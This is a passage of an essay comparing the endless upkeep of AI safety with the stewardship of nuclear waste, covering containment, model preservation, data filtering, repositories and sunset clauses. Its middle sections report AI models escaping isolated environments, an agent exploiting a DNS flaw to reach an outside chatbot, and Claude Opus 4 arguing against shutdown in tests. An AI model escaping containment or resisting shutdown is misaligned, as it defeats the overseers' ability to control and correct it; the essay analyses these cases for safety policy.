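As a way out, Yudkowsky and Soares propose buying time for biotechnology to make people much smarter, so that researchers could build superintelligence safely on the first attempt. These researchers would be clear-headed enough never to expect an engineering project to finish on time unless it would. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the best plan they can think of that "maybe has a chance of working".

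One problem is that enhancing human intelligence through embryo selection or editing would be slow. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise a child's IQ by only about 2.5 points, using the genetic data available then. Better data would increase the gain, and editing many genes at once might do far more, but nobody has shown that such editing is safe. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that at least 70 countries ban pregnancies with edited embryos. A child conceived in 2030 would probably not be leading a laboratory before the 2050s, so the halt would have to last at least that long.

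Cleverer people might also be no more careful. Isaac Newton, for example, spent decades on alchemy. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that they mean people far more capable than Newton, but we have no experience of how such people would behave. Such people would presumably also be better at discovering the cheap training methods that the halt is supposed to keep out of reach. If even a few of them worked on those methods, the plan could cause the failure it was meant to prevent.

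Some AI companies hope instead that AI systems will do most of the alignment research, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues think this could work but call it an irresponsible gamble. Systems safe enough to use might not be capable enough to solve the problem, and more capable ones might not be trustworthy.

### Guarantees that pass from one AI system to the next

Another approach is to build the restriction into the AI systems. Patell and Guest consider this as a way to reassure countries that might otherwise attack the United States first, for fear of what it would do with powerful AI. American systems would not help destroy another country, either because they lacked the necessary abilities or because they would refuse even when their operators asked.

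Each system would have to pass the guarantee on to its successor, as an AI custodian would. The chain would need no human custodian as long as every handover worked. But a system that never received the guarantee would have no reason to restore it.

Here too, the chain conflicts with keeping AI correctable. Suppose a system has wrongly learned to treat economic sanctions as a threat to a country's survival. If engineers can correct that mistake, they can also delete the guarantee, and so could a less restrained government.

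Patell and Guest also describe a weaker measure that avoids this conflict. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published rules for how their models should behave, and institutions could make those rules hard to remove. People could still correct mistakes, but the protection would depend on officials and companies continuing to defend it. It might not have to last long, because rivals who expected to catch up with the United States would need reassurance only until they did.

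### What developers have promised

AI companies already do some upkeep of their own. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes how the company contains its most advanced models. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives many of the details. OpenAI trains these models without internet access, behind three layers of separation. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out, and it keeps repeating these tests.

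OpenAI has good reason to keep testing. In July 2026, one of its research models escaped its isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 20, an agent in training exploited a flaw in the service that translates internet names into addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks to two independent layers.

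Barriers that contain this year's model may not contain next year's, so testing has to continue for as long as OpenAI trains stronger models. The same goes for the written safety arguments that the company wants to require before training continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* explains that each new level of capability brings new complexity, and that the company expects its guidelines to change. The containment tests also depend on the quality of the testers, and AI models from one company may overlook the same holes because they tend to make similar mistakes.

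OpenAI's emergency stop uses a central system called the Control Room, which can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If the Control Room goes down, the output of the company's most advanced research models stops too, just as a chip stops working when its licence expires. The emergency stop therefore needs less attention in this respect.

If OpenAI stopped training models, it would no longer need to contain new ones, but it would still have to protect the finished ones from theft for as long as it kept them.

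Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of its models "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". The promise covers every model the company has released publicly, and models that its staff use heavily from then on.

Anthropic's commitment to keep retired models is partly a safety measure. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being shut down and replaced, and sometimes behaved badly when it had no acceptable way to prevent this. A model might have less reason to resist retirement if Anthropic won't delete it. Anthropic also wants to keep old models available for research, and thinks models may have welfare of their own. It interviews them before they retire and records their preferences, though it doesn't promise to act on them. Claude Opus 3, which retired on January 5, 2026, was the first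 to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

Storing the weights is cheap, and a disk can survive some neglect. The promise is weakest if the company closes, because it names no successor and no fund. Weinberg worried about the same gap when nuclear utilities go bankrupt. Most companies don't last long, though a buyer could keep the weights. It is also unclear whether storage on an unused disk would satisfy a model that objected to retirement.

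### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them or monitor everyone who uses them, so any safeguard has to work unattended. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a weak safeguard here, because anyone with the weights can easily train the refusals away. A developer could instead remove dangerous material, such as texts on making viruses deadlier, from the training data before training, so that the model never learns it.

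Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered text, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training them further on up to 300 million tokens about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this further training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed.

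Filtering had a smaller effect in another 2025 experiment, at Anthropic. Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut a model's advantage over random guessing on questions about those weapons by only about a third.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model was about as weak at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Encouragingly, filtering worked better on bigger models, though even the largest was far smaller than today's leading models.

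The main loophole is that filtered models can still use dangerous information when someone puts it in the context, for example through a search tool, as O'Brien and colleagues found. Attackers can also gather more text than the researchers' 300 million tokens, which were equal to only about 0.05 percent of the models' original training data.

Filtering is therefore a passive safeguard with a limited life, like a dry cask. A filtered model doesn't get more dangerous on its own, but the cost of teaching it what it lacks will probably fall. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of AI in general still needs endless upkeep, because every developer would have to filter every new model.

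### Can AI safety ever be finished?

Some people conclude that the work of AI safety never ends. *Non-termination*, an essay that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected for relying on a language model, argues that safeguards decay as AI systems and the people around them adapt, so the problem can only be managed. Repeated patches are weak evidence for this, since early aircraft also needed constant redesign.

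A stronger argument starts from how computers correct errors. A computer can repair a damaged file because it has an intact copy to compare it with. Nobody has a correct copy of the effects that an AI system should have on the world, so someone has to watch what the system does and judge the results. The world also keeps changing, partly because of the system itself, so last year's tests cover less and less of the situations it encounters. An automatic checker doesn't solve this, because it is another complicated system that needs checking.

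The best reply is that the checking may never end, but people needn't always do it. An AI system that wanted to stay safe would look for its own faults, ask for help when it was unsure and take care over its successors. It wouldn't have to track every effect it had, just as a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without tracking each molecule of air. It might need to keep only a few important things, such as people's survival and their control over their own lives, within generous margins. If it got steadily better at this, the risk could fall fast enough that the total stayed small, even over an unlimited future.

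This reply seems right in principle, because the argument about error correction shows only that perfect tracking is impossible, and safety may not require it. But the reply depends on a kind of system nobody yet knows how to build. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. So AI safety needs constant maintenance for now, whether or not it always will.

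The claim would look much weaker if an alignment method developed for one model kept working without changes on several generations of far more capable models. Even then, people would have to decide how much to trust a system that maintained its own values, since it might also resist attempts to correct those values.

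## Should later generations be handed a commitment or a finished safeguard?

Nobody knows how to finish the work of AI safety, but engineers believe they can seal spent nuclear fuel deep underground so that protecting people from it takes no further work. Writers on the ethics of nuclear waste have long disagreed about whether to do this. Some want to leave later generations a finished safeguard, while others want to leave them waste they can monitor and reach, along with a commitment to look after it.

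### The case for finishing the job

The International Atomic Energy Agency's safety principles of 2006 say that later generations must have adequate protection without having to do much themselves. The people who produce the waste have to find a safe, practicable solution and apply it. A committee of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency had given fuller reasons in *The Environmental and Ethical Basis of the Geological Disposal of Long-lived Radioactive Waste* (1995). Its argument is roughly this:

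1. The people who benefit from nuclear power should deal with its waste, as far as they can.
2. Later generations should be at least as safe as people expect to be today.
3. Nobody can count on later societies being stable, or on better technology arriving.
4. A sealed repository can keep people safe without their help, and a store can't.
5. Therefore the people who benefit should build a repository and seal it, instead of leaving others a store to guard.

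The committee accepted that a store keeps options open and doesn't require anyone to predict the far future. Each generation would only have to give the next one the skills, money and opportunity to deal with the waste, an idea the committee called a "rolling present". But if one generation puts off building a repository because storage is cheaper, it has no reason to expect its children to choose differently. The committee also thought that people get used to a nearby store and gradually ignore it, and that the danger grows if nobody maintains the store.

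### The case for rolling stewardship

In 2013 a Canadian review panel was considering a plan by the utility Ontario Power Generation to bury reactor waste, though not spent fuel, less than a mile from Lake Huron. Gordon Edwards, who leads the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, opposed it. Edwards and Del Tredici (2013), in *Examples of Rolling Stewardship Beyond One or Two Generations*, argued for an alternative called rolling stewardship:

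1. Nobody can verify a prediction that a repository will hold for hundreds of thousands of years.
2. If it leaks, people can protect themselves only if they know about the waste and can get to it.
3. Once people seal a repository and leave, they will eventually forget what is in it, and the waste will be hard to reach.
4. Each generation can train and equip the next, and one of them may learn how to destroy the waste.
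5. Therefore people should keep the waste watched and retrievable until they have a real solution.

The stewards would repackage the waste in better containers from time to time. About every 20 years, they would hold a "changing of the guard", when the new stewards would study the waste afresh.

Joanna Macy, a Buddhist teacher and activist, had reached a similar view by about 1990. Under the ethic based on her work, posted on Naropa University's *Nuclear Guardianship* page, later people have a right to protect themselves, and deep burial prevents them from doing so. Macy imagined guardian sites where people would repair the containers and meditate. When an interviewer for the Context Institute asked how anyone could pay for a quarter of a million years of storage, she agreed that nobody could, but she expected people to do the work for the same reason they look after their children.

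Relying on spiritual devotion is less naive than it sounds, since some of the world's oldest organisations offer people something spiritual. But a quarter of a million years is about 10,000 generations, and nearly all of them would have to be devoted enough to keep repairing the containers.

When the Canadian panel asked for examples of rolling stewardship, Edwards and Del Tredici admitted that these were hard to find. Most of the examples they gave were failed disposals, such as Asse and Love Canal, where people had to start looking after waste because burying it had gone wrong. These cases are better evidence that burial can fail than that stewardship can last.

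Edwards and Del Tredici challenged the utility in turn to name one long-lived poison that people had successfully abandoned for even a century. The ethicist Kristin Shrader-Frechette had made a similar objection to burial in 1993, according to *Confessing Anthropocene*. Their challenge is fair, but neither side has a long enough record to settle it.

Their best example was Canada's own plan for spent fuel, which allowed for up to 300 years of monitoring. If stewardship can work for 300 years, they asked, why not for another 300? But the risk of a lapse accumulates over time. A custodian with a 0.1 percent chance of lapsing each year would probably last 300 years, but has only a 0.7 percent chance of lasting 5,000.

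### A leak in 5,000 years or a lapse next century

Suppose engineers can build a repository that is safe for 5,000 years and then has a 10 percent chance of leaking. The alternative is a store that is perfectly safe as long as somebody tends it. Its custodians hope someone will find a permanent solution, such as a way to destroy the waste.

If the custodians lapse at a rate of *a* a year and a solution arrives at a rate of *s*, the chance that the lapse comes first is *a*/(*a* + *s*). Over 5,000 years that gives:

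| Lapse rate per year | Solution after 100 years on average | After 1,000 years on average | No solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 95% | practically certain |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% | 39% |

If a lapse did as much harm as a leak, the store would be the better choice only where the figure is below 10 percent. That requires custodians at least 20 times as reliable as a 50-year-old constitution, and a solution that arrives fairly soon. Nuclear Engineering International's *A deontological solution to the waste problem* suggests possible solutions for the next 100 to 1,000 years, including turning the waste into shorter-lived materials, preventing the cancers it causes and sending it into space. The OECD agency's committee doubted that turning it into shorter-lived materials could ever deal with all the long-lived waste.

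Highly competent later generations would not necessarily be better off with a store, because people who could run one for 5,000 years could probably also find and treat a leak from a repository. The store needs competence without a break. Two centuries of chaos starting in 2600 could be disastrous for people living near a store and make no difference to people living above a good repository.

The two failures would also cause different harms. A lapse next century would expose people to waste near the surface that still contained a lot of caesium-137. After 5,000 years the caesium would be gone, but 87 percent of the plutonium-239 would remain, and a leak might go unnoticed for a long time. The radioactivity of uranium-rich waste keeps rising for more than 100,000 years, as Yasuda, Fumoto and colleagues (2024) explain in *Consideration on the Intergenerational Ethics on Uranium Waste Disposal*,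 so its custodians would most likely be there when it was least dangerous.

The case for leaving the bill to later generations depends partly on their being richer. If economies grew by 1 percent a year for 200 years, a fixed bill for guarding the store would take about a seventh of the share of income it takes now. But growth might stop, and the OECD agency's committee doubted that money invested today would be enough to get the physical work done many generations later.

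It also rejected discounting, the practice of giving harms less weight the later they occur. At 3 percent a year, discounting would divide a harm in 5,000 years by about 10^64, so the deaths of everyone on Earth would count for far less than a cent. A planner who discounted at that rate would choose whatever was cheapest over the next century or so.

People who will live 5,000 years from now can't consent to today's decisions about waste. Burying it in a repository exposes them to a risk they never accepted, while keeping it in a store leaves them with upkeep they can't safely stop. The store gives them more choices, though, because they can still bury the waste if they have the money and skill.

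People alive today can at least be asked whether they accept a repository. In January 2020 the Saugeen Ojibway Nation, whose territory includes the site by Lake Huron, voted 1,058 to 170 against the repository, and the utility dropped the plan. Much of the waste stayed in storage buildings on the same territory, where it still needs tending.

For spent fuel, the case for a finished safeguard seems stronger, provided that a country has suitable rock and a design that survives hard scrutiny. That doesn't mean every hazard should be sealed up. The National Research Council's 2000 committee thought it fair to leave a cleanup to later generations if the risk is low, if present technology can't do the job or if the cost to society would be unacceptable. It thought it unfair to leave them a problem that people can manage now but that will foreseeably become much harder. By that test, spent fuel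 should go underground, while the arsenic at Giant Mine may have to wait for a treatment that works.

### Leaving the tunnels open for a while

Most countries planning repositories look for a compromise. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Reversibility of Decisions and Retrievability of Waste* (2011) distinguishes reversibility from retrievability, which are easy to confuse. A project is reversible if its managers can go back on earlier decisions. They build it in stages, with hold points where they decide whether to continue, wait or turn back, preferably by criteria agreed beforehand. Waste is retrievable if people can get it out again.

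Retrievability is a matter of degree. Lifting a canister out of an open tunnel is much easier than digging one out of a sealed repository, but a society with enough money and determination could do either. Designers can make retrieval easier by using longer-lasting containers and filling the tunnels with material that is simpler to remove. Swiss law requires that retrieval remain possible. *We do not expect the need to retrieve the radioactive waste*, from Nagra, the company planning the Swiss repository, describes how it would retrieve the waste.

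Nuclear Engineering International's *Setting out a UK disposal strategy* recommends "phased geological disposal", in which workers first store the waste on the surface, then move it underground where they can monitor and retrieve it, and finally seal the repository when they judge it safe. This partly meets Edwards's objection, because workers could correct a mistake that showed up early, such as a bad batch of canisters, but it wouldn't help with corrosion that only became serious after 5,000 years.

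The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency found general agreement that a nuclear waste repository must be safe enough to license without relying on anyone to retrieve the waste later. Otherwise designers could excuse a weak design by saying that someone can always take the waste out.

Keeping waste easy to retrieve also has risks. Nuclear Engineering International warns that a longer, more complicated operation could leave a repository badly sealed and expose workers to more radiation, and that people might try to get at the waste during political turmoil. The risk of theft can grow with time, because much of the radiation that makes spent fuel dangerous to steal comes from caesium, which decays much faster than the plutonium in the fuel.

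An open repository also needs constant attention, like a store at the bottom of a shaft. People have to pump out water, guard the entrance and keep enough money to close it. If the custodian has a 0.1 percent chance of lapsing each year, the chance that it lapses before closing the repository is 5 percent if the repository stays open for 50 years and 26 percent if it stays open for 300. Sealing each room once it is full, and leaving only the main tunnels open, would make a lapse less dangerous.

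### Five rules for Giant Mine

At Giant Mine nobody has a finished safeguard to offer, so the residents had to ask what a decent commitment would look like. Raffensperger (2011), in *Principles of Perpetual Care*, proposed five rules in a paper for the local group Alternatives North:

1. People today have a duty to leave later generations a healthy planet.
2. Governments should protect the commons, meaning things that people share, such as air, water, wildlife and culture.
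3. People should act to prevent harm even when the science is uncertain.
4. People affected by a site, especially Indigenous peoples, should take part in decisions about it and be free to refuse.
5. Plans for the site should work with natural processes, and rely as little as possible on machinery that needs energy and special skills.

These rules are too broad to settle many arguments, but Raffensperger's advice on applying them is more specific. No solution should count as final until the site is clean, so the search for a better one has to continue. The Review Board later ordered independent reviews every 20 years. Monitoring should come with response plans, so that if the frozen ground starts to thaw, for example, staff already know to add thermosyphons or restart the freezing plant. The present generation should provide as much of the money as possible in advance, and the authorities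 should formally apologise.

Raffensperger puts another principle, "never again", before all five. She accepts that perpetual care by humans is impossible and that every site will eventually lose people's attention. The only reliable way to avoid failing at such a commitment is to avoid creating the need for it. In her guardianship ethic, Macy likewise demands an end to the production of radioactive materials.

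Raffensperger's most original suggestion is a legal guardian for future generations, who would speak for them in every decision about the mine and could withhold consent. The guardian would have to guess what those generations would want, but at least one person would have the job of objecting. However, such offices can lapse too. Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and didn't appoint another when the first one's term ended in 2006. Hungary appointed a similar ombudsman in 2008 and merged the office into a general ombudsman's office in 2012.

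Some of the paper's reasoning is weaker. Raffensperger says the yearly cost of care must be multiplied "essentially by infinity", but a finite fund with a steady return could pay it indefinitely, though keeping the fund going is the hard part. She also says the song "Ring Around the Rosy" has preserved the memory of the plague of 1665. Folklorists doubt that it has anything to do with the plague, so it's a better example of how people can keep singing something without knowing what it means.

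### A custodian that won't stop

A custodian can also be too faithful. If a perfectly reliable machine had run the English chantries, it might still be paying for masses for people who died in 1400, using rent from land that the living could use.

Thomas Jefferson made the classic argument against this kind of arrangement in a letter to James Madison on September 6, 1789. He began from a principle he thought self-evident, "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something without owning it or ruining it for the next person. Jefferson argued that a man's rights over his land end when he dies, so he can't oblige the next holder to pay his debts. He thought a generation, being just a collection of such people, can't bind the next one either.

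He then used a French table of deaths to work out how long a generation lasts. Half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. After that, the majority who had agreed to something would be gone. He concluded that public debts should be repaid within 19 years, and that every law and constitution should expire after the same period.

Madison replied that some debts, such as those taken on to fight off an invader, mainly benefit later generations, and that descendants who inherit improvements can fairly inherit part of the cost. He also worried about what would happen if a government expired before people had agreed on another.

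Jefferson's argument supports parts of both positions on nuclear waste. His objection to debt counts against leaving later people a waste store to pay for, and his objection to binding laws counts against leaving them a safeguard they can't change. But his remedy of letting laws expire doesn't work for a physical hazard, because a poisoned mine stays poisonous after people stop looking after it.

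Keeping a commitment faithfully is more dangerous when the custodian has power over people. In March 1861, Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have permanently stopped it from abolishing slavery in the states. A few states ratified it, but the Civil War intervened, and in 1865 a different amendment abolished slavery. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill points out that almost every past generation had some values that people now find abominable. It would be a surprising coincidence if the present generation were the first to get everything right. If AI systems could enforce a constitution for thousands of years, as he thinks possible, they could also preserve the present generation's mistakes.

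The harm a custodian does by staying too long varies greatly between commitments. If a custodian guards a waste site for a century after the waste has become harmless, people lose some money and the use of a field. If an institution with an army of obedient robots enforces a badly chosen rule for an extra century, several generations may lose their freedom, so that kind of custodian needs to be much easier to stop.

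### Sunsets, reviews and amendments

A sunset clause, which makes a law or agency expire unless someone renews it, is the closest thing in use to Jefferson's proposal. It removes unwanted commitments, but can also end ones that nearly everybody wants. In July 2023 the US House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend a programme that checked security at chemical plants a terrorist might attack. One senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme expired within days. In 2019 the Texas legislature failed to renew the state's plumbing board, and the governor kept it going with emergency powers that were still in force after a hurricane.

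Even a popular commitment would be unlikely to survive many renewal votes. If a vote were held every 20 years and the commitment had a 95 percent chance of being renewed each time, it would have about an 8 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years.

A scheduled review is safer than a required renewal, because the commitment continues even if the review goes badly. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970 for 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely and agreed to keep reviewing it every five years. The 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without agreement on a final document, but the treaty stayed in force. If it had needed unanimous renewal at each review, it might well have lapsed.

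But reviews alone don't prevent lapses. Staff can hold them late, as they did with many Superfund reviews, or fill in the forms without looking hard at the site. Each review also gives a government short of money a chance to question whether the work is still necessary. And if a commitment is bad, the reviewer may have no power to end it.

Amendment rules provide that power. Jefferson considered the objection that later generations could simply repeal old laws, but he thought an expiry date would leave them freer. Factions and special interests can block a repeal even when most people want it. Making amendment easier reduces this problem, but it also makes it easier for a careless majority to drop a protection whose benefits lie far in the future.

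The ban on mining in Antarctica, in force since 1998, handles this fairly well. From 2048 the countries that run the treaty can call a conference to review the ban, but it stays in place unless they have first agreed on binding rules for mining. Anyone who wants to remove the protection has to replace it with something. (There is a way out, since a country can withdraw if an agreed change doesn't take effect within three years.)

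A similar rule would suit a waste site. The custodian could change its pumps and methods freely, but the duty to protect people would continue until independent tests showed that the danger had gone. Sunset clauses are better suited to powers to search, arrest or punish people, because a government that has to ask for these powers again must explain why it still needs them. A ban on dangerous AI is a harder case, because it would need such powers and a short lapse in them could be disastrous. A sunset clause for the ban might be safe only if the renewal vote came years before the expiry date, leaving time to fix an accidental failure to renew.

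Human custodians can deal with bad rules informally, by not obeying them. Ottoman judges bent the terms of old waqfs, and officials quietly stop enforcing laws that no longer make sense. An AI custodian that never bent its rules would need a formal procedure for changing them, and anyone who gained control of that procedure could use it to switch off the protection.
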